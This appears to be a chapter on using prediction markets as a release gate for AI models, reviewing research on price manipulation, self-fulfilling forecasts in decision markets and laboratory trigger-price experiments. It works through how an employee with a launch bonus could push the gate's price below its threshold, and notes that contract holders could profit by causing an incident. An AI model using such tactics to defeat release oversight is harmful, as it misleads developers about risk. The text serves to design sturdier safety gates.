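A trader may mislead other traders simply to make more money in the market. She can bluff, trading against her own information to profit later from the error she causes, or she can wait until the end to trade. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for both tactics under the market scoring rule, the formula behind Hanson's automated market maker. In the other experiments described here, traders deal directly with one another.

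Jian and Sami varied how the pieces of information were related. Pieces of information are complementary when they are worth more together than separately. In a release market, for example, one engineer might know that a model can exploit a software flaw, while another knows that many customers' systems have that flaw, and each fact is only mildly worrying without the other.

When participants traded in a fixed order, complementary information reached the price more slowly and people delayed their trades more, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that they would bluff more, but they did not. When anyone could trade at any time, as in most real markets, the predictions failed altogether, and prices were less accurate than with a fixed order. A developer running a small internal market could adopt a fixed order quite easily by asking each engineer to trade in turn. It would still have to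 worry about the employee with a launch bonus, an incentive Jian and Sami did not set out to study.

### Prices that never got near 5%

These experiments provide almost no evidence on whether market prices can distinguish a 4% risk from a 7% risk, which the release gate depends on. The assets' possible values were usually equally likely, so traders started from a probability of a half or a third, and prices often stayed far too high even without manipulators.

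In three periods of Deck and colleagues' session without manipulators, seven of the eight clues indicated that the asset was worthless. The ideal price was 1.5, but the average prices were 56, 53 and 44, and the closing prices were 10, 50 and 50. Prices can have a correlation of 0.69 with the ideal price and still be this far off, because correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together, not how close they are. A gate that blocked any release with a price above 5% would have blocked all three, although the ideal price was well below that threshold.

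## Manipulation in real markets

Manipulation can affect prices in real markets for two months, according to an experiment much larger than earlier studies. Economists who studied real attempts at manipulation used to think these markets were sufficiently protected because, unlike in the laboratory, traders may have weeks to correct a false price and newcomers can join them. In a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found little "discernible effect on prices, except during a short transition phase".

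### Pushes that faded

Some of the early evidence comes from horse racing. A racetrack pools all the bets on a race, and the odds on each horse depend on its share of the pool, so a large bet changes the odds at once. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 and then cancelled them at no cost. He compared each horse he bet on with another that had started at similar odds. His bets visibly moved the odds and attracted a little extra money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero. The draft, Camerer (1996), had concluded that these markets "could not be successfully manipulated". The published version is more cautious and suggests that some bettors read information into the large bets while others did not.

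This is only partly reassuring for a gate, because Camerer was testing whether one large bet attracts others, and he withdrew his money. A manipulator would leave her bet in place until the developer had read the price.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studies three US election markets. The oldest operated in New York between 1880 and 1944. Newspapers printed its odds, party operatives bet in it openly, and each side accused the other of buying favourable odds. In 1916 people bet $158 million there (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent.

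Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points around an alleged Democratic push and began to fall back on the second day. Alleged Republican pushes lowered it by about two points for a day. With races for governor and mayor included, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic push. Half of the accusations came within four days of the vote, so some of these effects may have lasted until election day.

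Recovery was much faster on TradeSports, an online exchange, in 2004. On 15 October a single trader's sales drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the fall was no longer statistically detectable. A 13-point drop in September lasted about an hour. Rhode and Strumpf note that the October trader may still have succeeded if the aim was publicity. The trades involved about $20,000 and received coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000.

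In 2000 one of the two researchers also made uninformed trades on the Iowa Electronic Market, a university exchange that limits each trader to $500. The researcher invested in the presidential race on 11 occasions, mostly about ten days apart, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which side to back. The investments totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. They raised the price of the chosen side by an average of 4% of its value within half an hour. Other traders reversed half of the rise within two hours and the rest within twelve.

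Some attempts to move prices in the Iowa market had longer effects. Trades in the second half of the campaign raised prices by about 8%, and half of that rise remained after five hours, even though the market had grown since the first half. When the trades were in two related contracts at once, their effect took about a day to fade, perhaps because someone with real news would also buy both.

The Berlin state election of 1999 is the usual counterexample. An email about one of the two markets on that election went round the mailing list of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party. Trading in the party's contracts rose afterwards, but so did trading in every other party's. Some researchers nevertheless count Berlin as a successful manipulation. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, however, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) conclude from historical cases like this that people clearly try to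 manipulate markets, but that it is hard to tell whether they succeed, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise.

### 817 markets pushed at random

Rasooly and Rozzi got around this problem by pushing hundreds of prices at random. They used Manifold, whose users trade in a currency called mana. During the experiment, users could buy 100 mana for a dollar and convert their winnings into charitable donations at the same rate, but not into cash. An automated market maker sets the prices. In the simplest case it holds y Yes contracts and n No contracts, quotes n/(n + y) as the probability, and keeps the product yn constant. If someone spends x mana on Yes, the price becomes

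(n + x)² / ((n + x)² + yn).

With 1,000 contracts of each kind, the price starts at 50%, and about 106 mana, or $1.06, raises it to 55%.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bought Yes until the price rose by five percentage points, in the second they bought No until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. Every market had at least ten traders and at least 30 days left to run. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana ($2) to move by five points, so moving the 556 markets in the first two groups cost at most about $1,100 in total. Artificial intelligence was the most common topic, with 103 markets.

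The pushes created a ten-point gap between the average prices of the two pushed groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, all highly statistically significant. Some markets had resolved by day 60, which fixed their prices near 0% or 100% regardless of the pushes. Among the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

The comparison with the untouched markets suggests that upward pushes may last longer than downward ones. After a week, prices in the Yes group were about 4.4 points above the untouched group's, and prices in the No group were about 3.1 points below. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance (p = 0.12). If it is real, the release gate would be more exposed to a rival who wants to block a release than to an employee who wants to force one through.

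The last column of the table applies the average rate of recovery to the employee's push, from 7% to 4%.

| Time since the push | Gap between the pushed groups | Share of the push remaining | Price in the release market |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 points | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 75% | 4.8% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% | 4.9% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% | 5.3% |

At this rate, a single push would keep the price below the 5% threshold for more than a month. The employee wouldn't need to trade in the last ten seconds, as the laboratory manipulators did, and averaging prices over six hours wouldn't prevent the manipulation.

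### Which markets recovered

Recovery depended on the kind of market.

| Market | Gap after a week | Share of the push reversed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 47% | 0.096 |
| Question not on Metaculus | 7.7 points | 23% | |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 51% | 0.041 |
| No trading in the previous 24 hours | 8.1 points | 19% | |
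| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 points | 33% | 0.056 |
| Number of traders below the median | 8.3 points | 17% | |

In the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 each, other people reversed 37% of the push in a week. The same reversal would bring the release market back to 5.1%, just high enough to block the release. If the push reversed at the rate found for questions that were also on Metaculus, the price would be 5.4%.

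These differences are only suggestive. Rasooly and Rozzi assigned the pushes at random, but not the number of traders or the presence of a Metaculus forecast. Questions that Metaculus also lists may be the ones people follow more closely. Only 76 markets, about 9% of the sample, were on both sites, and two of the three differences are not significant at the 5% level.

The researchers' explanation for the role of Metaculus is plausible, though. A trader who sees a price of 55% and has no other estimate may take the price as evidence. In their simulated market of traders with different beliefs, trading reversed only about 40% of a five-point push with 11 traders and 82% with 61. It reversed none of the push if the traders adopted the market price as their own belief. An outside forecast gives traders another estimate, so a developer could make its release market more robust by publishing a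 separate pool's forecast beside the price.

The small rewards for correcting these markets also help explain why so few people did. Someone who knows the right price is 50% and finds that a $2 bet has pushed it to 55% can expect to earn about ten cents by moving it back.

### Redeemable currency and larger markets

In late 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, which users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi used these markets to test whether people correct prices more eagerly for real money. They pushed prices in 110 of the markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 and a maximum of $175. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days. Manifold then suspended most of these markets, which ended the experiment.

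Prices in the redeemable-currency markets recovered by 42% in six days, compared with 25% in a week in the main experiment, which used mana. But the redeemable-currency markets also tended to be more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, recovery was similar, at 43% with redeemable currency and 51% with mana. The type of currency therefore seems to have mattered less than whether people were trading.

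All of these markets were small. Those in the main experiment averaged 27 traders at the time of the push, and those in the follow-up averaged 14. Le's median Kalshi contract, with 47 trades, is similarly small, but a national election market is much larger. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that a push of a given size might last even longer in a very large market, since reversing it would cost more and other traders might mistake such an expensive trade for a sign of inside information. They did not have the budget to test this. The quick recoveries on TradeSports suggest the opposite.

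The limit on cost also kept most very low and very high prices out of the sample. Nobody can push a 4% price down by five points, and pushing a 7% price down to 2% is expensive under Manifold's formula. The recovery rates in the release market's column therefore come mainly from markets priced well above 7%.

A five-point push also leaves a price that looks reasonable, which may be why its effect lasted. Traders would probably have been more suspicious of a jump from 50% to 90%. An employee who needs to move a price by only three points is therefore less likely to arouse suspicion. She could also push again whenever the price starts to recover. Rasooly and Rozzi did not do this, so they think their results understate what a determined manipulator could achieve.

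### Why one market can't settle the question

The earlier studies and this experiment may disagree partly because most of the earlier ones looked at single episodes. When a trader pushes a price from 41% to 49% and it returns to 41%, other traders may have reversed the push, or bad news for the candidate may have brought the price down. If the price stays at 49%, the push may have lasted, or good news may have arrived. To measure the effect of the push, we would need to know what the price would have been without it, with everything else the same.

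Rasooly and Rozzi's standard errors imply that ordinary news and trading moved the price of a typical market in the sample by about five points in a week and 16 points in 60 days. On average, 2.8 points of each five-point push remained after 60 days. An effect that small would be undetectable in a single market, given the 16 points of ordinary movement. It shows up only in the average of hundreds of markets, where good and bad news largely cancel out.

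Single episodes give better evidence about large, brief manipulation. When a price falls 44 points in three minutes without any news and recovers within minutes, there is little doubt that someone manipulated it. But people notice these episodes because the price moved suddenly and then returned. If someone moves an obscure market by three points and the price stays there, people have no reason to notice, so the known cases probably make manipulation look shorter-lived than it is.

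A second market on the same question can provide the missing comparison. In the Iowa experiment, some trades went into only one of two contracts that both depended on the candidates' vote shares. The other contract's price hardly moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake those trades for news. The comparison fails if traders copy the manipulated price into the second market, or if the two prices normally differ.

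### Six minutes and seven million dollars

Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland, had one case of each kind during the 2012 US presidential election. The short one happened on 23 October, the morning after the last debate. According to International Business Times' *Massive Position On Intrade Presidential Betting Markets Causes Wild Swing, Some Suspect Manipulation*, the price of a Mitt Romney victory rose from 41% to over 49% in seconds and fell back within six minutes. The economist Justin Wolfers estimated that the buyer had spent $17,800 and lost about $1,250.

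Wei (2012), in *Trying to game Intrade*, treats the spike as one investor's attempt to help Romney and calls it a bad investment. Wolfers was less sure about the motive, since a trader might have typed the wrong number. Either way, a gate that read the price during those six minutes would have been wrong by eight points. Using the average price over six hours, with every minute weighted equally, would have reduced the error to less than 0.15 points.

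The second case lasted for months. In the weeks before the election, Barack Obama's price was 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair, a British exchange. *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, argued that one person willing to lose $1 million could have caused the whole difference. The post also gave two reasons to doubt that this had happened. Nobody had moved a large sum to Intrade to profit from the low price, and Obama's rich supporters had not tried to push it up.

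Rothschild and Sethi later obtained a record of every trade, with account numbers in place of names, and analyzed it in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015). One account had bought Romney contracts and sold Obama contracts throughout the campaign. It lost $6.9 million and supplied about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks.

The same trader's orders were most visible on election day. That afternoon, Intrade's order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30%, and offers of more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. These orders kept Romney's price from falling and Obama's from rising. Obama's price rose on Betfair as results came in, but stayed near 70% on Intrade. The trader spent over $375,000 holding the prices in place between 7:30 pm and 9 pm, then withdrew as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to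 finish voting. Obama's price on Intrade quickly rose to the Betfair level.

This sudden rise is unusually good evidence that the orders had been holding the price down. The episode also shows how correction can fail in a large market. The other traders could see a better price on Betfair and stood to make a large profit, but they needed more than $100,000 to break through the ceiling and could not transfer money to Intrade at short notice. The developer would have the same problem if its release market took a day to accept deposits and the employee pushed the price an hour before the reading.

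Even here, the price difference between the exchanges measures the manipulation only approximately. Betfair charged different fees, used pounds and attracted different traders, so the two prices might have differed without any manipulation.

### Telling belief from manipulation

The trader who lost $6.9 million may have wanted to distort the price, or may only have believed that Romney would win. Rothschild and Sethi compared the possible motives with the record. Someone who simply thought Romney was underpriced should have bought Romney contracts on Betfair, where they were cheaper. However, Americans would have found Betfair difficult and costly to use, so the researchers couldn't rule out sincere belief.

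Rothschild and Sethi thought the trader was less likely to be hedging. A trader who stood to lose from a rise in share prices might have bought Romney contracts as insurance, because in 2004 share prices had risen and fallen with the Republican candidate's chances. But when Obama's price dropped from 71% to about 65% around the first debate of 2012, share prices fell slightly, so the insurance would not have worked. They considered political manipulation more plausible, because a candidate who seems to have a chance can raise money and keep volunteers more easily. The trader stopped defending the price just as the last swing state finished voting, which fits this explanation.

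In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump had moved Polymarket's price, which again raised the question of whether a large trader was trying to move the price or just to make money. Théo, the French trader who placed the bets through four accounts, told the newspaper that he only wanted to make money, and that he had commissioned private polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote. A trader who wants a good price has reason to hide the size of his purchases, and using several accounts helps him do that. Trump's victory doesn't reveal Théo's motive, because a manipulator who bet on Trump would have profited too.

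A trader's motive may not matter much to the accuracy of a single price. A rich trader who sincerely but wrongly believes that the chance of an incident is 1% can distort the release market's price as much as one who is lying. But motive affects when a trader stops. A sincere trader stops trading once the price reaches his own estimate, wherever the 5% threshold is, while a manipulator keeps trading until the price crosses that threshold. If one account repeatedly brings the price back to just under 5% shortly before a reading, the developer has good reason to suspect manipulation.

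The motive was clearer in a Polymarket episode of September 2024. The site had listed a side contract that paid out according to which candidate led its presidential odds on a particular day. Traders who stood to gain from that contract traded heavily in the main market to change the leader, but failed. They were much like the employee with a launch bonus, since both would be paid if a price was on the right side of a threshold at a known time.

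### Moving the outcome instead of the price

A trader can also interfere with the event that decides who gets paid, rather than with the prediction market's price. This is relatively easy if the contract depends on the price of something else. Since 12 February 2026, Polymarket has offered a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. If Bitcoin is close to its starting price in the last few seconds, a trader who holds the Yes side can buy Bitcoin to push it above that price.

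In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract's launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the contract was priced near even, when a push was most likely to change the result. About a quarter of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds in the near-even windows, compared with a tenth in the others.

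The researchers classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When the contract's price implied a 90% to 100% chance for one side just before the close, that side normally lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows where the late trading went against that side, it lost 34% of the time. The 821 accounts that the researchers identified as gaining from these windows made $8.2 million in two months, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders.

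These figures don't prove manipulation on their own. Real news also causes heavy late trading and upsets, and most of the price movement did not reverse within ten seconds. Dai and colleagues also identified the manipulators by their profits, so the group may include traders who were just lucky.

A change in Polymarket's rules provides stronger evidence. Bloomberg reported the first version of the study in July 2026, and in August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual late trading largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, the study's method identified 921 accounts, which had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Over an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000. Accounts chosen for their past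 profits would probably have done worse anyway as their luck ran out, but that wouldn't explain why the late trading on Binance also stopped.

A longer window also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts used the same settlement rule, but trading on Binance rose by only about 7% just before the contracts closed, with no detectable effect on the price. More ordinary trading takes place in fifteen minutes, so Bitcoin's price is less likely to finish so close to where it started that a small push can decide the result.

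The release market pays out based on whether a serious incident occurs within 90 days, so someone who holds Yes contracts could profit by causing one. Averaging prices doesn't prevent this, and deepening the market to protect its price increases the incentive. The subsidy that raised the cost of pushing the price from 4% to 6% to $10,000 could also pay traders about $1.4 million if an incident occurred, even if one of them had caused it.

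Somebody has to decide whether an incident was serious, and that ruling may be easier to influence than the event itself. On Manifold, the user who creates a market usually also decides its result. If the developer's own staff made the ruling, traders would expect some leniency and price the contract lower. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident is 8%, but traders think the staff would admit to only half of such incidents. The contract would be worth 4 cents, and the gate would release the model even though nobody had manipulated the price.

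## When acting on a forecast changes the forecast

A gate can change the outcome of its own market even if every trader is honest. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of causing a serious incident if the developer releases it, and no chance if the developer holds it back. The gate allows release only if the contract's price is below 5 cents. If traders expect a release, they price the contract at 8 cents, so the gate holds the model back and the contract will pay nothing. Traders who foresee this sell until the price is below 5 cents, but then the gate releases the model and the risk is 8% again, so neither price matches the risk that results from it.

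Traders who understand the rule may keep the price close to 5 cents, because a clear move in either direction would bring about the opposite result. The price could stay there even for a model with a 30% risk. The developer might learn to treat a price near 5 cents as a warning, but the same problem would return once traders knew this.

Forecaster pools also have this problem. A forecaster who expects the gate to stop a dangerous model can honestly answer that an incident is unlikely. The gate also makes forecasts harder to check, because an unreleased model causes no incidents. If a forecast of 20% blocks a release, the developer can't tell afterwards whether it prevented a disaster or was a false alarm. The developer can therefore check calibration only for forecasts below its threshold.

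### When a price prompts a rescue

Economists have studied this problem in bank supervision, where regulators are often urged to watch market prices. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) models a decision maker who can't see a firm's true condition, infers it from the firm's share price, and steps in if the firm seems weak.

Suppose a bank's shares would be worth between $2 and $8 without a rescue. A rescue adds $2, and the regulator wants to rescue only banks whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $5. If a weak bank's shares would be worth $3.50 without a rescue, traders who expect one will pay $5.50. A sound bank whose shares are worth $5.50 without a rescue also trades at $5.50, so the regulator can't tell from that price whether to rescue the bank.

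No set of prices solves this if the regulator has no other information. If two banks in different conditions had the same price, the regulator would treat them alike, and their shares would then be worth different amounts. If every condition had its own price, the regulator could work out each bank's condition and rescue exactly the weak ones, which would bring back the shared price of $5.50. Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of a consistent price as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they expect to lose money.

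All of this happens even though the traders in the model know the bank's condition perfectly. Whether the regulator can infer that condition from the price depends on how much the regulator already knows. The price narrows the bank's condition to two possibilities $2 apart, so a regulator whose own estimate is never off by more than $1 can tell which is right. A developer in the same position would need decent safety tests of its own to interpret its release market, which weakens the case for using the market as a substitute for testing.

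Bond and colleagues also examined several remedies. Publishing the regulator's estimate, or watching the prices of both shares and debt, helps only if that estimate is already fairly good. Committing in advance to a rule based on the share price alone, as a gate does, avoids the breakdown of trade. But the regulator must then depart from its preferred decisions across a range of conditions at least as wide as the effect of the rescue, here $2. Only a second market, on whether the rescue will happen, works in theory however little the regulator knows. If shares cost $5.50, the bank is weak if a contract paying $1 in the event of a rescue costs 95 cents, and sound if it costs 5 cents.

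Speculators can also have less incentive to trade on their information when a government acts on the price, as Bond and Goldstein (2009) find in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*. This problem would be extreme in the release market. Suppose an engineer discovers a flaw that raises the chance of an incident from 3% to 20%. If she buys Yes contracts until the price passes 5 cents, the gate blocks the release and her contracts pay nothing. She does better by stopping just below 5 cents, and the developer then releases the model.

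### A laboratory test with a trigger price

After the 2008 financial crisis, many economists proposed that banks issue contingent capital, bonds that turn into shares when a bank is in trouble. Some wanted a regulator to decide when to convert the bonds, while others wanted the bonds to convert automatically when the share price fell below a set value. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital Triggering Mechanisms* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2011) compared these arrangements in an experiment with 424 students, using the dollar figures given above but with conversion in place of a rescue.

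Ten students traded shares for 110 seconds at a time. For six students a share was worth its true value, and for the other four it was worth 60 cents less, which gave the two groups a reason to trade. Each student knew what a share was worth to her but not which group she was in, so only trading could reveal the true value. In periods without conversion, the median price was on average 21 cents from the true value. Three other students then acted as the regulator. They saw only the median price and earned money for converting when the true value was below $5. They were wrong about 25% of the time when the value was between $3 and $7, where theory predicts confusion, and 3% of the time otherwise.

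The researchers then replaced the regulator with an automatic rule that converted whenever the median price was below $5. This is the closest equivalent to the release gate. When the true value was between $3 and $5, and conversion was therefore needed, the rule failed to convert 38% of the time. Prices gathered around $5. Shares worth $3.50 would be worth $5.50 after conversion, so each trader wanted to buy at any price below $5.50, but if their purchases lifted the median to $5, the rule would not convert. Nearly all the errors occurred when the value was just below $5. The corresponding error for the developer would be to release models whose risk is just above 5%.

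Adding the second market that Bond and colleagues recommend helped less than theory predicts. Before trading shares, each student could buy or sell one ticket that paid $1 if the regulator converted. The regulators now missed hardly any necessary conversions, but they still made many unnecessary ones. When the true value was between $5.00 and $5.59, they were wrong almost 40% of the time, and the average ticket price was an unhelpful 52 cents. Davis and colleagues point out that ten people trading one ticket each make a very thin market. A deeper reason, they suggest, is that ticket prices forecast what the regulator will do, not what it should do. If traders can't guess how a confused regulator will react, a price near 50 cents is an accurate forecast.

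A fixed rule may still be better than discretion for this kind of decision. In a follow-up experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) found that a fixed trigger produced fewer errors than a regulator when conversion raised the value of existing shares, even when the regulator had private information or could delay. The regulator made fewer errors when conversion lowered the value of those shares.

An action that lowers the share price creates the opposite problem, a forecast that makes itself true. Suppose conversion costs shareholders $2 and happens automatically when the share price falls below $5. Shares in a sound bank worth $5.50 can trade at $5.50, and no conversion follows. But if traders expect a conversion, they will pay only $3.50, which triggers it. In the experiment, this rule caused needless conversions 33% of the time when the true value was between $5 and $7. Sundaresan and Wang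 (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, warn that several possible prices, or none, allow manipulation. A manipulator who pushes the price below $5 triggers the conversion, which makes the lower price correct, so traders have no reason to bid it back up. The release gate doesn't have this weakness, but a funder would if it withdrew money from any project that a market expected to fail.

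### Forecasts that nobody can score

The developer can avoid the circular price by changing the contract to cancel and refund all trades if the model isn't released. Traders then need to consider only what would happen after a release, so an 8% risk can trade at 8 cents. For a pool, the developer can add "if we release the model" to the question.

A forecast conditional on release can mislead if the developer also has private reasons for its decisions. Suppose a model is equally likely to carry a 2% risk or a 12% risk, and traders believe that internal tests would block four out of five models with the higher risk. They would price the conditional contract at about 3.7 cents on the dollar, because a release would suggest that the model had passed the tests. If the developer skipped the tests because of that price, the risk would be 7%.

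Because trades on the option not taken are refunded, forecasts about that option are also never scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who runs two markets to decide which of two programmers, A or B, to hire. The markets put the chance of finishing a project on time at 60% with A and 80% with B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she only raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, cancels the market on A, and pays her nothing. If she also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A, and she collects her reward for improving the forecast on A. She loses nothing on her false trades because the manager cancels the market on B.

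The same thing can happen at the release gate. Suppose the conditional contract stands at 20 cents in the automated market maker described earlier, with b at 1,000, and a trader believes the risk is 8%. If she moves the price to 8 cents, the gate holds the model back and she gets a refund. If she moves it on to 5 cents, the gate releases the model, and her expected profit is

0.08 × 1,000 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.92 × 1,000 ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ $47.

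She has no stake in the launch and knows the model should stay unreleased, yet the market rewards her only for getting it released.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this kind of manipulation in a decision market if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every rule that can leave some option with no chance at all. They also found a way out. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each reward by that chance. If an option has chance d and a forecast about it would normally earn s, the forecaster now expects

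d × (s/d) = s,

whatever d is. An option with a 5% chance has its rewards multiplied by 20, and one with a 95% chance by about 1.05. Forecasters no longer gain by changing the choice.

Suppose the developer releases a model 5% of the time when the price is above 5 cents and 95% of the time otherwise. The trader who believes the probability is 8% now expects about $55 if she stops at 8 cents and still only $47 if she goes on to 5, so she expects to earn more by being honest. But the guarantee applies only to each forecast taken separately, so someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading others first. It also assumes that forecasters don't mind risk and have no outside interest in the decision, so it doesn't cover the employee with a launch bonus.

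### Whether to release a dangerous model at random

Multiplying rewards by 20 also multiplies the sponsor's possible losses by 20. If the market opens at 5 cents with b at 1,000, the developer can normally lose about $3,000 to traders when an incident occurs. If it released the model on a 5% draw, it could lose about $60,000, and on a 1% draw about $300,000. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss has no upper limit as the chance of the draw approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that moves this risk to a third party.

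Insurance doesn't protect the people an incident would harm. If a 40% forecast is correct, a 5% chance of release creates a 2% chance of a serious incident. The developer would be accepting that risk only to keep its forecasters honest. Medical researchers also assign treatments at random, but normally when they don't know which treatment is better. The developer would sometimes have to release a model despite strong evidence against doing so.

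It might also refuse to act on the draw. If the forecast risk were 40% and the draw favoured release, managers would be under great pressure to ignore the draw. If traders expected that, the multiplied rewards would no longer give them a reason to forecast honestly. A ban on random releases when the forecast risk is above, say, 10% would be easier to keep, but it would remove the guarantee for all forecasts above that threshold.

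Random choice therefore seems reasonable for low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as which of two minor features to launch first, but not for a release that could do serious harm. For such a release, the developer could pay forecasters for predicting something it will observe whether or not the release goes ahead, such as whether outside testers find a severe flaw within 90 days. A severe flaw is only a proxy for an incident, but the developer could score every forecast. A flat fee would also remove the reason to lie, but it would give forecasters no reason to make an effort.

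### Two urns and a choice between them

Real people may not exploit cancelled markets as readily as theory predicts. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) recruited people online to trade contracts on two urns of 100 balls each. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls, and the participants knew which. A computer, acting as a decision maker trying to draw a black ball, used the prices to choose an urn. Its choice affected the traders only through their trading profit. Nearly half of the recruits failed a test of the rules and could not take part. In the rounds designed to tempt traders, manipulation paid on average about five times as much as honesty.

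In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone against an automated market maker.

| How the computer chose | Lower-chance urn had the higher price | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | No choice to make |
| At random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Higher price, but with some randomness | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

People manipulated prices when they could profit from it. The combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and about six points larger under either rule that used prices. But the manipulation had only a small effect on decisions, and the randomness meant to prevent it did far more damage.

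This is weak evidence against the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. Teschner and colleagues don't describe multiplying the rewards for unlikely choices, and that multiplication is what makes honesty profitable. Their computer also picked the lower-priced urn much more than 5% of the time. At 5%, the same prices would have led to about 24% wrong choices.

In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and manipulation seemed to disappear. The estimated effect of using prices was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points below zero to 9 above, which easily includes the six-point effect from the first experiment. The data are therefore too imprecise to establish Teschner and colleagues' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation because nobody can be sure of making the last move.

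Their paper also mentions a real market, the American Civics Exchange, which awarded monthly prizes according to current prices. It found traders manipulating those prices just before the deadline, so it switched to a random, unannounced closing time. To deter similar manipulation, the developer could read its release market at a random moment, which would be much safer than releasing models at random.

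### A prize for the wrong decision

When a price controls a decision, a trader who moves the price can win a prize from outside the market, such as the employee's launch bonus. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, reports an experiment with this kind of prize. Each of its 14 sessions had eight traders, four managers and 14 rounds of trading, for a total of 196 markets. In each round, one of three states was true, and each state had its own contract. The traders received clues like those Plott and Sunder had used, which together revealed the true state.

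The managers saw every transaction price from two minutes of trading, then voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and the status quo earned 100. In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would receive 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Everyone knew whether manipulators were present in half of the sessions, while in the rest the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance.

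| Manipulators | What managers knew | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 93% | 89% |
| Absent | 50% chance | 95% | 76% |
| Present | Present | 75% | 59% |
| Present | 50% chance | 68% | 58% |

Suspicion of manipulation alone did not worsen the ranking of the prices, but managers used the ranking less. When managers thought there might be manipulators but there were none, they would have earned an average of 374 units by always following the highest price, whereas their actual votes were worth 237. Status quo votes rose from 2% to 13%, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), with seven sessions of each kind. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

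Manipulators averaged more than 600 units each, compared with the 250 they could have expected by leaving prices alone. Even with manipulators present, the managers would have averaged at least 130 units by following the highest price. Instead, their votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have had by always choosing the status quo, because many voted for a policy despite prices that counted against it. They had some reason to distrust the prices, since in five of the 14 sessions the status quo would have been better than following the manipulated prices.

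An automated gate follows the price regardless of suspicion, so it would have avoided the losses that came from suspicion alone. It would also have followed manipulated prices to the wrong policy in a quarter to a third of the rounds with manipulators. A developer that lets staff override its gate should expect them to do so too often after a rumour of manipulation, and could ask them to give evidence against the price first. In the experiment, the size of the gap between prices was useful evidence. Even with manipulators present, the highest price was right in 25 of the 28 markets where it was at least four times the second highest. A release market with a single contract has no such gap.

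## AI forecasters and ensembles

A developer that distrusts its release market could instead get the forecast from an ensemble of AI models. The models don't receive a bonus for a launch, and the developer can rerun them whenever new test results arrive. The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as expert teams. It is less clear how much evidence the models' agreement provides if they were trained on the same text and given the same news.

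### From a question to a probability

A language model has no information about events after its training ended, so a forecasting system starts by searching for news. Lu and Zhang (2026) use a typical design in *The Corroboration Illusion*. The model writes five search queries, and a search program returns the 20 articles closest in meaning. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, then keeps and summarises the highest-rated ones. It then writes out its reasoning from the summaries and gives a probability. Language models generate text partly at random, so the answer can differ between attempts. The system makes five attempts and takes the median.

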